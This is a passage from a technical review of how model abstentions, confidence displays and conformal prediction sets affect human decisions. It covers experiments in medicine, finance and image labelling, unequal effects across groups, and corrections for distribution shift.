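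Straitouri and colleagues (2022) compare strict sets to aircraft systems that block some of a pilot's actions, and accept that experts may need to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. A one-click override would be effectively the same as the lenient version, with its lower accuracy. Requiring a written reason or a colleague's agreement might discourage casual overrides while still letting the doctor who knows about the cat choose outside the set, but none of these trials tested this.

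## Experiments on telling people that the model abstains

When a model abstains, a person has to decide the case without its answer. Researchers usually estimate how well this works by simulation. They combine records of what people decided alone with what the model would have answered, using the person's decision wherever the model would have abstained. This assumes that a doctor who reads "the model defers to you" decides exactly as she would if there were no model.

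A modest error in that assumption can cancel much of the expected benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model answers for the 720 clear photographs and is right about 95% of them. The doctor judges the other 280 herself. According to her records, she is right about 80% of the 240 dark spots and 15% of the 40 blurred photographs. If she accepts every answer the model gives, the simulation predicts 684 + 192 + 6 = 882 correct diagnoses, compared with 846 if she worked alone. But if the message unsettles her and she gets only 70% of the dark spots right, the total falls to 858, which removes two thirds of the gain. The message could also make her more careful, which would increase the gain.

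### A deferral message on wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption with the wildlife photographs described earlier. They asked 198 people on Prolific whether an animal was present in each of 80 photographs, all of which their abstention rule had passed to people. The software either showed or hid the model's prediction, and either showed or hid the message "AI model deferred". Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of the four combinations. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them.

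| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% right | About 56% right |
| Deferral message | 61.9% right | About 59% right |

On average, people were right 60.4% of the time with the deferral message and 57.4% without it (*p* < 0.001). Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% (*p* = 0.003). The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from these averages. A prediction with a deferral message is similar to an answer with a low confidence score, and people did about three percentage points better when they saw the message alone.

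The predictions hurt because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. Where the model was right, people usually gave the same answer without its help, so seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. Where it was wrong, people were close to guessing, and the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. At those rates, showing predictions would help only if the model were right about more than 63% of the photographs it handed over. Its accuracy on all such photographs in the test data was 57.7%, so the harm in practice would probably be less than one point.

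The benefit of the message is less certain than the *p*-value suggests. The researchers think that people inferred that a photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people took. Participants also didn't know that the model had deferred on every photograph. Someone who saw the message on half of them could have assumed that the rest were easier and paid less attention to those. The comparison would then partly measure the harm from omitting the message. Everyone in the experiment knew about the model, so the results show that the message matters but not how people would have done without a model.

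Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every task. They gave the survey to two experts on the wildlife project, and both did better when they saw the message, but showing them predictions had a slightly different effect.

### Withholding part of a diagnosis

A hospital patient can have several conditions at once, so a model can abstain on one and answer on the others. In a paper revised in 2026, Jabbour and colleagues studied this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. In a survey based on 45 real cases, the clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The model scored each cause from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning "likely".

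Every clinician first treated three patients without the model and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, which no clinic could do with a new patient. They withheld 28 of the model's 135 outputs, and only about 11% of those 28 were right. A confidence threshold, such as those in the section on building an abstention rule, would withhold many more correct outputs and display some confident mistakes. The model was right about 74% of the time overall, so a rule that abstained at random would mostly withhold correct outputs. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians react to an abstention, but gives little evidence of how much a real abstention rule would help them.

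The table covers only decisions about conditions for which the researchers had marked the output as harmful. A false positive means treating a condition the patient does not have, and a false negative means not treating one the patient has. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | No model | Output shown | Output withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75%) | 50% (36–65%) | 55% (40–69%) |
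| False positives | 40% (18–67%) | 55% (28–79%) | 41% (19–68%) |
| False negatives | 31% (22–42%) | 41% (31–53%) | 42% (31–53%) |

The intervals are wide, partly because the 28 outputs came from only 23 patients and some cases were much harder than others. The statistical tests allow for differences between patients and between clinicians, so they can detect a change even where the intervals overlap. Seeing the wrong outputs lowered accuracy significantly (*p* < 0.001). With the outputs withheld, accuracy was not significantly different from the unaided 62%, but it still differed by seven points, so the result is little evidence that the clinicians were deciding as if there were no model.

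The rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% when the model abstained (*p* < 0.05) is stronger evidence against the assumption. When a patient had a condition and the model's output was wrong, clinicians in the other group saw a score that meant "unlikely". Telling clinicians that the model deferred was apparently as bad for these patients as telling them the condition was unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

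This comparison has a weakness because the three unaided patients always came first, so clinicians may have been more tired or hurried by the time they saw the abstentions. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the result very well, though, because false positives stayed at about 40%. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that abstention prevented the extra false positives that wrong outputs caused, but none of the extra false negatives.

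### Why clinicians may have undertreated

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the abstention to mean that the patient did not have the condition. To continue with the survey, the clinicians had to choose the correct explanation of an abstention, which said that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. But someone can pick the right explanation on one screen and still be influenced by a missing score a few minutes later.

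If clinicians had consistently read the message as "no", they would also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without the model, but the overall false-positive rate didn't fall. Among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, it fell from 36% to 28%, while false negatives rose from 31% to 41%. Both changes would be expected if they read an abstention as "no", but the group had only 66 participants and the intervals are very wide.

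Another possible explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and give the pneumonia less thought. This could not have happened with the wildlife photographs, where the model made only one prediction per photograph. It may partly explain why a deferral message helped in one experiment and did harm in the other.

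The clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained. On a four-point scale, the average rating was 1.17 without the model, 1.20 with all the scores and 1.27 with some withheld. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people may try harder when a case seems difficult, but that impression could also make a clinician hesitate to treat.

The effect seemed to depend on experience with clinical decision support tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, false negatives rose from 30% without the model to 43% with abstention. Among the 78 who had, the rise was only from 35% to 37%. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test it for significance. The clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

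### What a person can infer from an abstention

Treating an abstention as meaningless can also be a mistake. If we suppose that the blurred photographs have a 15% chance of showing melanoma, about 8.5% of the clinic's 1,000 patients have it. The model answers only for the clear photographs, where the chance is 3%. Among the 280 patients for whom it abstains, about 23% have melanoma, so a doctor who knows how the rule works should become more worried when the model abstains. If she has already reached the same conclusion from the photograph, she shouldn't count the evidence twice.

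This inference is valid only for an abstention rule based on low confidence. Other rules give an abstention other meanings:

| Why the system gives no answer | What the person can reasonably infer |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence is low | The case is probably hard, and less common diagnoses may be likelier than usual |
| Past records favor the person on cases like this | The person is probably better than the model here, but the case may be easy or hard |
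| The person's first answer looks better than the model's | The first answer is probably worth keeping |
| The designer withholds answers at random | Nothing |

The same message, such as "no answer available", could therefore reasonably lead a doctor to order another test under one rule and to trust her first impression under another. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians also could not tell from the message that the withheld outputs were nearly always wrong. A clinician who knew this and could guess what the model would have said should have concluded the opposite.

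### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

An abstention is easier to interpret when the person has already answered. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Each person made a first estimate for 50 defendants. The system then either showed a risk model's estimate and let the person revise theirs, or showed no advice and recorded the first estimate as final.

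The system determined when to give advice by comparing the person's estimate with the risk model's. The researchers had trained it on 6,250 earlier estimates to predict when the model's figure would be closer to the outcome than the person's. Two people assessing the same defendant could therefore be treated differently, which would not happen under a confidence threshold.

The main score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates, so higher is better. An estimate of 30% for a defendant who kept to the terms scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

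| When people saw the model's estimate | Average score | Advice copied exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the system predicted it would help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned rule gave advice on 37% of the cases and did better than constant advice. Withholding advice at random did worse, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases. The rule in the last row again requires knowing the outcome in advance. Its result shows how much a perfect rule could add, and how much a simulation that uses true labels can exaggerate the benefit of a real rule.

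The learned rule also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, people using the rule missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. False alarms fell from 38% to 23%. Clinicians given selective advice also missed more cases, but the cause must be different in the defendant study. People there could not change their estimate when the system gave no advice, so they could not have misread the lack of advice on that case.

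A system can apply the same idea without asking for a first answer. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing information about a case *x* as

$$\text{value}(x) = P(\text{person wrong without it} \mid x) - P(\text{person wrong with it} \mid x).$$

They prove that the best rule shows the information where this value is positive or, if the designer can show it in only a limited share of cases, where the value is largest. Suppose the doctor judges 80% of dark spots correctly on her own and 75% when she sees "mole, 66%". Showing the answer has a value of −5 points, so the clinic should hide it. If the answer raised her accuracy to 85%, the clinic should show it, even though the model's confidence would still be 66%. Uncertainty measures how hard a case is, which can be a poor guide to whether the display will help.

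The researchers first tested their learned rule on records of people judging whether emails were fraudulent. People were right 79% of the time without a model's advice and 76% with it. Showing advice only where the rule predicted a benefit, which was at most about 30% of the emails, raised accuracy to 81%. Showing it on the emails whose classification was most uncertain never did better than showing none. These results come from simulations, which assume that a person whose advice the system withholds will decide like the people in the records who had no advice.

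In two live studies with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues compared the learned rule with letting people request help. One task was to name the objects in noisy photographs, and the help was a conformal prediction set with a 95% coverage target. People were right 80% of the time when the rule selected the cases for help and 77% when they selected them themselves (*p* = 0.025). On the email task, they were right 82% and 83% of the time, respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

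People in the email study followed the advice 85% of the time when it came unasked and 96% when they had requested it. The comparison covers the same emails, but people who ask for advice on an email are probably the most willing to take it. Neither study included a group that always saw the help or one that never did, so neither can show whether showing sets selectively is better than showing one every time.

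### How abstention changes the use of other answers

Abstaining on some cases can affect how people treat the answers they see. Noti and Chen found that, in the group that got advice at random, people who happened to receive less of it were more likely to follow it, which they call a scarcity effect. But following advice more often isn't necessarily an improvement. The random group copied the advice more than twice as often as people who always saw it, yet scored lower overall.

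In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of abstention on whether people accept advice depends on how expert they think they are. They analyzed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. About half the participants had an assistant that always gave advice. For the others, the assistant showed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions from the third to the sixth. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

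Among people who rated their financial skills highly, those who had seen abstentions accepted the later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had not. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1% after abstentions and 73.4% without them, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect of seeing abstentions differed significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.016).

The self-rated experts with the abstaining assistant seem to have kept listening to advice rather than become more trusting. When their first answer was poor, they accepted advice 61% of the time before the first abstention and 67% afterwards. Among those given constant advice, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice. Self-rated experts reported less effort with the abstaining assistant, but in the researchers' own analysis, lower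 effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the extra acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

Constant advice has another drawback if people can switch it off. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could turn an AI's advice off and on at any time. They could be prompted to turn it off when it seemed irrelevant, and they were slow to turn it back on even when it would clearly have helped. A doctor who gets useless suggestions on easy cases may therefore miss a useful one later. But a clinic can't assume that more abstentions will keep everyone engaged, because the less confident users in the finance experiment may have reacted the other way.

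### Withholding the score or showing it

An experiment comparing abstention with a confidence score must give similar uncertain cases to people with and without the score. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with statements from Wikipedia. People judged whether each statement was true and could look it up online. The language model GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that it was true.

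The researchers first measured how often 1,501 people were right at each displayed probability. They used the results to design several systems, then tested five of them on new participants.

| Who decides | What the person sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Person, every statement | No score | 68.9% |
| Person, every statement | Exact score | 72.3% |
| Person, every statement | One of three scores | 72.5% |
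| Model if confident, otherwise person | No score | 74.7% |
| Model if confident, otherwise person | Exact score | 74.9% |

The model alone was right 73.3% of the time. The last system used the model's answer whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. Hiding the probability on the statements people decided made almost no difference (*p* = 0.44). People were right about 62% of the time when the probability was 50%, and their accuracy changed little across the uncertain range, so the exact number was of little use to them.

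The researchers told the people who saw no score that 57% of the statements in this group were true, compared with about 65% of all statements. Unlike the clinicians, these people didn't have to guess what it meant when the system passed them a statement.

The system with three scores may be the most relevant for a doctor who has to make every decision herself. It replaced each exact probability with the average for its range, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. The 57% score stood for any probability from 40% to 68%, so it worked much like an abstention with a base rate attached. People did as well with the three scores as with exact ones, but about 3.5 percentage points worse with no scores at all. This suggests that a designer can make the uncertain scores less precise without harming decisions, provided the confident ones stay visible.

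People also put less effort into statements on which the model was confident, spending about 40% less time when the displayed probability was near 100% than when it was 50%. They were still less accurate than the model on the statements where it was confident, because they overruled it too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true.

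These results depend on how good the model is. When the researchers repeated the calculation with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best system still passed some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

### An answer without its confidence

People who overrule a good model may do better if they see its recommendation without the exact score. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025) with 149 loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided on 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five displays, and earned a bonus for approving loans that were repaid and denying those that were not.

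The specialists were right 68% of the time without the model and 70% when they saw its repayment probability. When they saw only whether the probability was above 50%, they were right 74% of the time and decided about three seconds faster per application than when they saw the probability itself. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% gave no clear improvement over working without the model.

The cut-off at 50% works by grouping doubtful recommendations with strong ones. Suppose a specialist sees a repayment probability of 55% and rejects the applicant because of a low income. If she instead sees only "above 50%", and scores of 55% and 95% are equally common, the average chance of repayment is 75%, so she is more likely to approve. If she approves, she will be wrong in 45% of the doubtful cases instead of 55%.

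That gain exists because the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. If they had always followed its recommendation, they would have been right 82% of the time. But hiding the model's uncertainty could lead a doctor to ignore useful information that the model lacks. The loan experiment did not include abstention, which would be the better display for that doctor because it leaves the uncertain cases to her.

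The best display for uncertain cases therefore depends on what the person knows that the model doesn't. If she knows nothing more, the display should give her a clear recommendation. If she does, hiding a weak answer may keep her from following the model's mistakes, as it did with the wildlife photographs. Withholding a prediction set can also make sense when it is too long to use, as the longest sets were in the image-labelling trial by Zhang and colleagues.

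### Wording and training

None of these experiments compared different ways of wording an abstention, so advice on wording is largely guesswork. "The model defers to you" is a weak candidate because it sounds like a compliment to the doctor's skill and doesn't explain why there is no score. A clearer message might be "The model is too uncertain to assess pneumonia. Pneumonia has not been ruled out."

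A designer could also state how often the condition occurs when the model abstains. For the dark spots and blurred photographs, the display might read "No answer. Of past patients for whom the model gave no answer, 23% had melanoma." The doctor can then see what to infer from the abstention, and an auditor can check the figure against records, as with a coverage claim. Agarwal and colleagues told their participants something similar about the statements without scores. The figure would have to come from patients whose diagnoses the clinic eventually learned, and would need updating if the abstention rule changed.

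A trial of a new message should measure false negatives separately from overall accuracy. It would need about 300 decisions per group on conditions that patients really have to get an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false negative rate from 42% to 31%. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same clinician or about the same patient are not independent.

Good instructions may help too, but they are hard to write. Wolczynski and colleagues tested successive versions on 360 people before their experiment, until readers understood them well. They still had to exclude participants who failed a comprehension check in the main experiment, so their results describe people who understood that the assistant would sometimes give no advice. In a clinic, people who don't understand this will also use the system.

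Practice with feedback might help more than instructions, since it helped people correct for misleading confidence scores in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Clinicians could practice on old cases in which the model abstained, learning after each case whether the patient had the condition. The smaller effect among clinicians who had used decision support tools makes such practice worth trying, though it is weak evidence that practice was the reason for the difference.

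A clinic could also ask doctors to assess every condition before they see any scores. A missing score for pneumonia could then be less likely to make a doctor overlook pneumonia, because the doctor would already have considered it. Noti and Chen collected first answers this way but did not let people revise them when the system gave no advice. A trial would need to allow such revisions to test whether assessing first protects patients from undertreatment.

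## Unequal effects across groups and under changed data

Most of the guarantees and results described so far are averages over many cases. Suppose 800 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have light skin and 200 have dark skin. The prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 760 of the first group (95%) and 140 of the second (70%). Overall coverage is 90%, as the clinic claims, but patients with dark skin are six times as likely as those with light skin to get a set that omits the true diagnosis.

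Coverage can also differ by diagnosis. When Mehrtens and colleagues built sets for the seven skin diagnoses, overall coverage met the target. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles but below it for the other six diagnoses, including melanoma.

### A separate threshold for each group

A designer can guarantee coverage for a few groups named in advance, although no useful method can guarantee it for every individual photograph. She sorts the calibration photographs by group and computes a threshold for each group from that group's scores. The rank argument then applies within each group. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

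Calibrating each group separately takes more data. If the clinic has 1,000 calibration photographs, 800 of light skin and 200 of dark skin, the standard deviation of long-run coverage is 1.1 percentage points for light skin and 2.1 for dark skin. Dividing the patients further by sex and age could leave some groups with only ten photographs and a standard deviation of about eight points.

Separate thresholds also change the length of the sets. To raise coverage from 70% to 90% for patients with dark skin, the designer has to include more diagnoses in their sets, while the sets for patients with light skin get shorter. The average length can rise considerably. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in predicting people's income brackets with a model that was right only 31% of the time. Using a separate threshold for each racial group lengthened the average set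 from 5.35 labels to 7.16, at almost the same overall coverage.

*With Malice Towards None* (2019), which first argued for equal coverage across groups, treats differences in prediction set size as useful information. Large sets for a group show that predictions for that group are uncertain, which should prompt the designer to collect more data on it. But the person using the set has to decide the current case without that data.

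### The disparate-impact trial

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, by Cresswell and colleagues, reports a trial that measured how much prediction sets help people with cases from different groups. The researchers recruited 600 people on Prolific and gave each of them one of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, or identifying the emotion in a voice recording. They grouped the photographs by the person's apparent age, the biographies by the subject's gender, and the recordings by the speaker's gender.

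In each task, 50 people worked without help and another 150 saw prediction sets, 50 for each of three kinds. The first kind used a single conformal threshold, the second used a separate threshold for each group, and the third used a cut-off that fixed the average set size, which carries no coverage guarantee. All three aimed for 90% coverage. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones and saw the correct answer each time.

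The researchers measured each group's benefit as the odds of a right answer with sets divided by the odds without them, adjusted for the difficulty of each case. The last column below shows the largest group benefit divided by the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit. The gaps are the largest differences between groups.

| Task | Type of set | Coverage gap (points) | Length gap (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
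|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Single threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Threshold per group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Fixed average length | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Single threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Threshold per group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Fixed average length | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | Single threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
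| Voices | Threshold per group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Voices | Fixed average length | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal than a single threshold did, but made the benefits less equal. With separate thresholds, the odds of a right answer rose by 37% for photographs of the youngest group and fell by 9% for the oldest. Someone who is right 60% of the time without help would be right 67% of the time for the youngest group and 58% for the oldest.

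The evidence for any one group is weak. The oldest group made up 6.5% of the test photographs, so each display produced only about 160 answers for that group, and the 9% fall was not statistically significant. The ratio also can't go below 1, so chance differences always push it up, but this happens with a single threshold too. The best evidence is therefore that separate thresholds gave the higher ratio every time.

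The researchers' explanation is that people's accuracy depends more on the length of a set than on its coverage. A model is usually less accurate for one group than another, so equalising coverage lengthens the sets for that group and shortens them for the other. People therefore get the least useful sets for the cases where they need the most help.

### Equal coverage or equal length?

The researchers recommend that designers equalize either the average set length across groups or the share of single-label sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* describes an expert, who is right whenever the set contains the truth, and a random guesser. Whether equalizing sets is fairer depends on which of the two the reader more closely resembles. Suppose a single threshold gives every patient two diagnoses, with 95% coverage for light skin and 70% for dark skin. Separate thresholds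 give one diagnosis for light skin and four for dark skin, with 90% coverage for both.

| Reader | Thresholds | Right, light skin | Right, dark skin | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Single | 95% | 70% | 25 |
| Expert | Separate | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Guesser | Single | 47.5% | 35% | 12.5 |
| Guesser | Separate | 90% | 22.5% | 67.5 |

Equal coverage removes the gap between groups when an expert uses the prediction sets, but makes it far wider when the user guesses. The participants in the trial had little training, and a dermatologist may be closer to the expert. If so, making the sets equally long for all groups would harm patients with dark skin, because their sets would omit diagnoses that the dermatologist could have recognised.

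The trial gives mixed support for equal length. Of the two displays without separate thresholds, the one with the smaller length gap had the less equal benefits, for both photographs and biographies. For biographies, the fixed-average sets differed in length by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet had a ratio of 1.34. The apparent link between length and benefit therefore comes mostly from the displays with separate thresholds, which may differ in other ways.

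Average set lengths can also mislead, because a comparison between groups can reverse within smaller categories, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian*. Suppose women get an average of 1.5 diagnoses for clear photographs and 4.5 for blurred ones, and men get 1.2 and 4.0. If 80% of the women's photographs are clear and 80% of the men's are blurred, women average 2.1 diagnoses overall and men 3.4, even though women have longer sets in both categories. A designer who tried to equalise the overall lengths would make the women's sets even longer. Equal coverage for women and men can also hide large gaps within smaller categories. Gao and colleagues adjust the conformal scores to reduce those gaps while keeping the coverage guarantee for each main group.

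Liu and colleagues, who include two researchers from the 2024 trial, compared more methods by having language models make the decisions. Their preferred method groups the labels instead of the people, so diagnoses of similar difficulty would share a threshold that is the same for every patient. This gave a good balance of accuracy and equal benefit, and methods with smaller length gaps tended to have more equal benefits on all four tasks. As in the human trial, separate thresholds were less equal than a single one on all three shared tasks, though that match would happen by chance one time in eight. The size of the effect matched poorly. For voices, separate thresholds helped one gender 28% more than the other when people decided, and 79% more when a language model did. The method needs a trial with people before a clinic relies on it.

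### Abstention can leave some groups worse off

A single confidence threshold can make a model abstain more often for some groups than for others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict pupils' answers to school questions, using a threshold that withheld about 20% of predictions overall. The models abstained on 15–18% of predictions for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, but at almost the same rate for boys and girls. The paper does not treat the age difference as unfair, because the predictions for older pupils were harder.

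A group can also get less accurate answers as the model abstains more. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which models learn misleading clues. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

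Suppose 100 patients have fluid but no tube. The model is right about 60 of them, with high confidence in 20 cases, and wrong about 40, with high confidence in 30. If it answers every time, it is right 60% of the time. If it abstains when it isn't confident, it drops 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and is right for 20 of the remaining 50 patients, or 40%.

When Jones and colleagues tested a model that identified hair color in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the model abstained more. On a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose more, from 77% to 95%. Abstention improved accuracy for every group when the researchers first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them, which requires knowing each training case's group.

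A designer can instead use the binomial bound to certify a threshold for each group. For a 5% error limit, this requires at least 59 error-free answers for a single group, or 90 per group when certifying five groups with a Bonferroni correction.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a version of this on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question types changed, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting thresholds by topic and difficulty level eliminated the violations for two of the three models on the easier benchmark, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The method limits each group's error rate but does not equalise how often each group gets an answer.

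Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that unequal abstention could amount to unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. For example, if a lender's model is less certain about applicants from groups with sparse credit records, those applicants would more often face a slower decision by a loan officer working without the model. Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer to show every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, though they acknowledge that this may not improve decisions. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people did slightly worse when they saw both the prediction and the deferral message than when they saw only the message. Showing every prediction may therefore treat people more equally but lead to more errors.

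### When new patients differ from the calibration data

Because coverage differs between groups, overall coverage can also fall when the mix of patients changes. If the clinic opens a branch where half the patients have dark skin, coverage there is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%, even though nothing has changed within either group. A change in how common each disease is can have the same effect, as Mehrtens and colleagues showed with images of tissue samples. Coverage can also fall when the images themselves change, for example because of a new camera or, as in the labelling trial, added blur and snow.

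How far coverage will fall is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks from one company supply-chain dataset, such as predicting payment terms or shipping conditions. Lee calibrated the sets on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on later data. The pandemic disrupted all eight tasks over the same period, but coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one and by 77 in another. It fell most in models that relied heavily on a single input whose values had changed.

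Prediction sets may not show that coverage has failed. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes chronic kidney disease models with a 90% coverage target. On a new patient population, coverage fell from 97% to as little as 22%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

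### Reweighting the calibration data

If the designer knows how the patients have changed, she can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of a photograph *x* is

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ among new patients}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the calibration data}}.$$

The threshold is then the smallest value *q* for which

$$\frac{\text{total weight of calibration cases with scores up to } q}{\text{total weight of all calibration cases} + w(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

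With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold. For the new branch, each photograph of dark skin has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each photograph of light skin has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. These weights restore average coverage at the branch to 90%, but coverage might still be 97% for light skin and 83% for dark skin. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. By the usual formula, 1,000 photographs with these weights are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted ones.

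*KMM-CP* (2026) gives two conditions for the guarantee, which it credits to Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues. The chance of each diagnosis for a given photograph must be the same in both places, and every kind of photograph that occurs among the new patients must be possible in the calibration data. The designer can estimate the weights from new photographs without diagnoses, but she can't use them to check the first condition. If melanoma is more common among the new patients, a spot that looks the same is more likely to be melanoma, so the condition fails. She would then have to weight the calibration cases by diagnosis, which assumes that each disease looks the same in both places.

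The guarantee also requires the true weights. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that errors in the weights can reduce the guaranteed coverage by up to their average size. If the weights are off by 0.1 on average, a 90% guarantee becomes 80%. A very unusual patient can also make the display list every diagnosis. With 99 calibration photographs of average weight 1, a patient with a weight above 11 has more than a tenth of the total weight, so the threshold becomes infinite. The full list is fair, because the calibration data provide little information about that patient.

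If the data change gradually, a designer can give recent cases more weight, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes. The coverage guarantee then weakens with the amount of drift, which the designer usually doesn't know.

### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Another approach makes no assumption about how the patients change. In adaptive conformal inference, which Lee credits to Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, the designer adjusts the working error level after each outcome, much as Noorani and colleagues adjusted their harm threshold:

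$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where α is the target error level, γ the step size, and $m_t$ is 1 if the set for patient *t* missed the true diagnosis and 0 if not. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 4.5 percentage points, which lengthens the next sets. Each success raises it by half a point, so nine successes cancel one miss. If the level falls to zero, the display lists every diagnosis, and if it reaches 100%, the display lists none.

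These limits keep $\alpha_t$ between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the changes over *T* patients then shows that

$$|\text{miss rate} - \alpha| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{0.9 + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

if the level starts at 10%. After 1,000 patients, the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the target, whatever happened to the patients or the camera.

Because this is a long-run average, many full lists in April can offset many misses in March, and good coverage for light skin can offset poor coverage for dark skin. The method also needs every patient's true diagnosis, so a clinic that learns the diagnoses of only its biopsied patients would adjust to the wrong miss rate. When Lee tried the method on the supply-chain data, it restored overall coverage but made the sets much less informative.

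### How well the repairs work on skin photographs

In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) calibrated prediction sets on one collection of skin images and tested them on two others, with a target of 95% coverage. They compared several existing methods with their own, CALCoDe. CALCoDe gives more weight to calibration images similar to the new image, sets higher thresholds for diagnoses that had poor coverage in earlier checks, and abstains on images unlike the earlier data. The table gives averages over four models and excludes the images on which CALCoDe abstained.

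| Test images | Method | Coverage | Coverage of worst diagnosis | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | APS, no repair | 92.7% | 44.0% | 5.95 of 7 |
| ISIC 2019 | More weight on similar images | 97.3% | 86.4% | 6.45 of 7 |
| ISIC 2019 | CALCoDe | 98.9% | 97.0% | 6.71 of 7 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | APS, no repair | 87.2% | 69.8% | 4.40 of 5 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | More weight on similar images | 99.8% | 98.9% | 4.99 of 5 |
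| PAD-UFES-20 | CALCoDe | 99.9% | 98.9% | 4.99 of 5 |

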